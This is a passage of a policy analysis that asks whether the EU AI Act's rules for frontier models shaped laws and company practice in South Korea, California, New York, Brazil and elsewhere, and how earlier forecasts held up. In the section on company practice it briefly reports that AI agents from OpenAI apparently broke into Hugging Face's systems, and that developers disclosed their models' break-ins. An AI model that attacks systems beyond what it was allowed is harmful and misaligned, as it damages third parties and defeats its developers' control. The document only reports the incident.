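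The drafting of South Korea's rules on frontier models is better documented than that of any other law in the table. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release on the detailed rules, explains that officials set the threshold at 10^26 after considering foreign practice, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". An annex notes that the EU uses 10^25 and California 10^26, so the officials knew the European figure and chose one ten times higher. The annex also cites the EU Act in support of excluding military uses, so they were willing to mention it when they agreed with it.

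The duties are to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to have a way of responding to accidents. They match what governments agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and the Seoul summit in May 2024, which South Korea co-hosted seven months before it passed the law.

South Korea's frontier duties apply only to models that meet the compute threshold, use state-of-the-art technology and pose broad and serious risks, according to *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a guide by the American law firm ZwillGen. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* concludes that very few models qualify. The EU also has a technical threshold, although the article presents such thresholds as the main difference between the two sets of rules. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would be in the EU's upper tier but have no frontier duties in South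 Korea.

Penalties differ even more. The maximum fine in South Korea is ₩30 million, or about €21,000, according to CEPA. A provider with €20 billion in annual sales could face an EU fine almost 30,000 times as large. The Korean ministry can also order a company to correct or suspend a service, which probably matters more to a large developer than the fine. Even so, a rule copied from the EU would give companies much less reason to change what they do if its penalties were as low as South Korea's.

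### California and the states that followed it

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further than the EU rules. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to advise on what should come next.

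*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took "trust but verify" as its principle and did not argue for any particular bill. Newsom signed the lighter SB 53 three months later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls the law the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems.

In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, a commentary for IAPP, Fine writes that California "followed suit" after the EU, as it had with data protection. Acting second does not show that California copied the EU. Shared features that are peculiar to the EU's rules would be better evidence, but SB 53 has neither the 10^25 threshold nor the EU code's attention to the manipulation of large populations. It covers catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts breaches of fundamental rights. SB 53 also requires large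 developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The EU Act has no such requirement, and the EU's rules may not cover those models at all.

The deadlines for reporting incidents are closer. Both California and the EU code allow at most 15 days, with shorter deadlines for worse cases. Earlier drafts of the code had the same arrangement, so Californian legislators could have copied it. But graduated deadlines are common in cybersecurity law, and California and the EU code apply them to different events. According to Freshfields, California treats the theft of model weights as a critical incident if it leads to injury. If nobody were hurt, the EU code would still require a report within five days, while California might not require one.

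California legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, the month the EU published its code, and removed it before the final vote. New York removed a similar requirement from its bill after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its version, which makes its law stricter on this point than the EU Act, whose articles don't require outside evaluation, although the EU code does, with exceptions. Given the timing, the EU could have influenced these bills, but the California experts had recommended outside evaluation a month before the code was published.

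When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, her office said it built on California's framework. An earlier version set its own cost threshold and singled out distilled models, probably because of DeepSeek's R1. The final text instead uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and its $500 million revenue test.

### Governments that did not follow

Brazil's AI bill is the clearest case of a country borrowing European language on frontier models. The Senate's text applies the term "systemic risk" to general-purpose systems and gives their developers extra duties. CEPA reported that industry had already watered down some of the bill's high-risk provisions while the lower house was considering it. The bill can't count as a success for the forecasts until it becomes law. Canada's proposed AI law, another possible case of EU influence, lapsed in January 2025.

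Vietnam's law, passed in December 2025, sorts systems by risk as the EU Act does, but that similarity is little evidence that the EU's rules for frontier models influenced it. Japan chose a law that promotes AI and relies on companies to cooperate. Britain's governing party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in 2024, but the government has not introduced a bill. Norway is adopting the AI Act itself because it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose treaty commits members to adopting most of the EU's market law, so its adoption doesn't test Bradford's theory.

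In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. Although the US federal government generally opposed regulation, the White House then considered a compulsory review before release. The order it issued in June made the scheme voluntary, according to CSIS. Several developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, also agreed to let a government centre test their models.

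In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, calls it a real compromise that is widely disliked. Obernolte accepted federal duties for developers, and Trahan accepted that federal law would override many state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Congress has introduced many AI bills but made little progress towards passing one. If this bill passes, American developers will have national rules based mostly on the state laws.

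### Where the similar rules came from

CSIS attributes the similarity between these laws to "coevolution", in which the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on several sets of rules at once, and doubts that the EU exported its model. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped chair the drafting of the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, one of the code's vice-chairs, co-wrote the California report. Some campaign groups that worked on both sides of the Atlantic had the same funders.

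The dates support this explanation. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, before the EU had agreed on any duties for frontier models. Biden's executive order followed in October and the Bletchley summit in November. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks describing the risks they would not accept. The first draft of the EU code came six months later, and SB 53 after that. The requirement these rules most clearly share, a written and public safety framework, therefore began as company practice.

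CSIS may give the American order slightly too much credit when it writes that the order's compute threshold became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. Spain's proposal for the meeting of 24 October 2023, six days before Biden signed the order, already sorted models by training compute. The order may still have influenced the threshold the EU chose.

Europe could have influenced American rules even if both drew on the same voluntary practices. The EU turned those practices into legal duties, so an American legislator could point out that companies were already meeting similar demands in Europe. OpenAI made this argument in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, asking California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 lets the state accept some federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, but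 not the EU code.

That letter is the best evidence for the part of Bradford's theory that predicts companies already following EU rules will want compatible rules at home. The evidence weakened in June 2026, when OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposed a national framework based on the consensus among state laws. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this "reverse federalism" because the federal government would take over rules that the states had tried first.

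### What companies do outside Europe

The evidence on whether the rules for frontier models spread through companies is in the risk reports, incident reports and training summaries that the Act and the code require, and in the timing of model releases.

OpenAI has published a long safety report with its main models since GPT-4 in March 2023, and other developers do much the same. These reports describe a model wherever the company sells it, but the practice can't be an effect of the EU duties, which began in August 2025. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Oxford researchers that found close agreement between company frameworks and the EU code, as one would expect because the code was built on company practice.

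The full model report is new, and it goes only to the AI Office. A company could easily give the same report to the American or British government institutes that test its models, but none has publicly committed to doing so.

xAI is the most plausible case of a European rule changing what a company does worldwide. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and promised a final version within three months. It missed that date. The final version appeared in August, weeks after xAI signed the code's safety chapter, and it doesn't single out models sold in Europe. The EU's deadline may have been the reason. California's legislature was debating SB 53 that summer, though, so the timing alone can't settle it.

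People anywhere can read the training-data summaries that companies post online for the EU, but companies do not seem to treat them as a normal part of a worldwide release. The Dublin lab that searched for them in August 2026 had trouble finding even Google's and Anthropic's. California's own law on disclosing training data has been in force since January 2026, so companies have a reason apart from the EU rules to publish such information for Americans.

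Incident reporting is the easiest duty to limit to one region, since each report goes to a particular authority. If a chatbot's dangerous advice contributed to a death, a signatory of the EU code would have ten days to tell the AI Office. The death would probably not count as a critical incident in California, where the law focuses on events such as loss of control and stolen weights. A developer could keep one internal log for both places and still send two different sets of reports.

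OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed their models' break-ins in July 2026. Neither has said that the EU's rules led it to do so, and Hugging Face had announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. In November, Virkkunen complained that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. That makes it harder to believe that the EU's rules prompted the disclosures, because companies following an EU standard for reporting should have told the Commission first.

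GovAI's study, which ran to May 2026, found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release in the EU. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not American citizens. Those controls restricted Europeans' access to the two models much more directly than the AI Act had.

Law firms have made bolder claims about the spread of these rules. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* describes a "return of the Brussels effect", because companies can now design one compliance programme for California and the EU. Its examples include notices telling people they are talking to a chatbot, so it bears only indirectly on frontier models. *California Dreaming*, by the Singapore firm TSMP, uses the phrase "Sacramento Effect" instead and expects California's rules to shape AI products far beyond the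 United States. Both firms explain what companies could sensibly do, but neither shows that a developer changed a model worldwide because of one of these laws.

The duties themselves suggest why the evidence is so thin. Companies were often already doing the work required on the model itself, such as testing it or protecting its weights. The new duties usually require a document that a company can send only to Brussels. The Act would have a visible effect if it forced developers to remove a capability or change their training. Most of its duties do not, although a company that follows the code must hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

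### Whether influence ran from Washington to Brussels

There are two arguments that influence also ran the other way. The better-known one, that American pressure softened the EU's rules, is much weaker than the other. The United States did press for softer rules, but the code kept its requirement for outside testing, the Omnibus left the model duties unchanged, and the AI Office began questioning American companies within weeks of gaining its powers.

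There is more evidence for the spread of ideas, some of which began in the United States. American companies wrote the first safety frameworks, and the 2023 US executive order on AI helped to make training compute the standard way to define a frontier model. The EU then chose a lower threshold, added harms such as manipulation and attached large fines. Because the EU's approach was partly American, a similar rule in California may come from the same American sources rather than from the EU.

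Brussels and Washington still compete to set the terms for others. On 12 November 2026, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* reported that European governments were resisting a stronger US-led alliance on AI. The dispute is poor evidence about frontier rules, but it counts against the idea that Brussels now simply follows Washington.

### The push for a global agreement in November 2026

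That autumn, EU leaders renewed their effort to get other governments to agree on AI rules. In September, von der Leyen announced that the EU would bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them slow the race to develop frontier AI, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, Hungary circulated an informal paper calling for international talks.

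On 13 November the leaders of the member states met in Dublin for what Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) called their first in-depth discussion of AI. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who had opposed the model rules in 2023, took part, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed letters defending them. Most of the announcements concerned investment, including about €30 billion for seven large computing centres. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation but announced no draft treaty.

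Three days later, the Financial Times published *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (2026). The Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary of the report, von der Leyen saw an opening to discuss global rules with Congress but expected it to take time. Virkkunen was raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Echikson and Bologa (2026), in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*, also saw potential new partners among the Democrats.

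Congress can't give the EU much without the president's support. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) puts the Democrats at 256 House seats and 55 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. The president would also have to negotiate any treaty. WilmerHale expects hearings and demands for documents, which Democrats can start without Republicans. These could produce information useful to European regulators.

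Proposals for what a global agreement should contain still differ widely. Three European policy organisations asked EU leaders to support Canada's idea of an international Technology Stability Board. On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, proposed a more intrusive approach, in which a team of EU experts would join companies during development and testing and could slow or stop work on a risky model, as 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reported. Tanács noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also suggested bringing in outside experts, but he thought voluntary promises from companies were not enough. The team would have access to models before release, the stage where the AI Act is weakest.

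EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Early December is too soon to call the EU's campaign a failure, since international agreements usually take years. But if the Brussels effect were working for these rules, the EU would have less need for one.

### How the forecasters did on frontier models

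Bradford's theory held up better than the predictions of politicians who relied on it. They expected the Act to repeat the GDPR's success without asking what its duties required. One of her conditions for EU rules spreading abroad is that the product is hard to split by region. Frontier models meet that condition, but the Act's new duties for them mostly produce documents, which are easy to split. By her reasoning, the European market should therefore have had less effect here than it had with the GDPR.

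Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in 2022 that companies would probably follow the EU rules outside Europe for some general-purpose models, depending partly on whether compliance would require changes as early as training. It mostly doesn't, so the lack of a clear effect is more consistent with the conditions they set than with their overall forecast. They also noted that some models might meet the requirements anyway, which now looks like the main explanation for the similarities.

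Their forecast for governments was partly right. They correctly predicted that the US federal government was unlikely to pass similar rules and that California was more likely to. But they counted a foreign law only if the EU had helped cause it, and neither the Korean threshold nor the Californian law shows much sign of that for frontier models. Brazil would be their best case if its bill passed with the systemic-risk provisions intact.

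Engler expected the Act to have only a moderate effect on foreign law, and his forecast about governments was the closest of the early ones. He had not considered general-purpose models, so he was right about them partly because his general scepticism happened to apply to them too. His comparison with LinkedIn suggested that companies would adjust a single worldwide product to European rules. Frontier developers do sell a single product, but nobody has shown that the Act made them adjust it.

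Almada and Radu's predictions were less accurate for the frontier-model rules than for the Act as a whole. They expected the Act's overall effect to be limited, which still looks right, but they named the rules for general-purpose models among the good candidates for a global standard. By late 2026 no government had copied the 10^25 tier. They also worried that the Act's weaknesses would spread with it, but so little of the EU's regime for frontier models has spread that there has been hardly any chance to test this. Some American laws omit discrimination and manipulation, but their legislators chose to do so rather than copying the omission from the Act.

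Forecasters in 2025 could work from a finished text. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* and Almada's later work both doubted the Act's global impact, and those doubts have held up. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) made a more modest prediction, that the code would offer valuable lessons even as many countries moved away from strict regulation. Illinois's requirement for outside evaluation is consistent with that prediction, though it is much harder to show that lawmakers learned from the code than that they copied a clause.

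CEPA acknowledged that its pessimism could prove wrong, because one failure in the headlines could lead politicians elsewhere to take up the AI Act as a ready-made model. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was that kind of failure. Over the next four months, public debate moved towards inspections, slower development and international agreements, and no government outside Europe is on record as proposing the EU's chapter on models in response. Four months is a short time for a legislature, so politicians elsewhere could still take up the Act in 2027.
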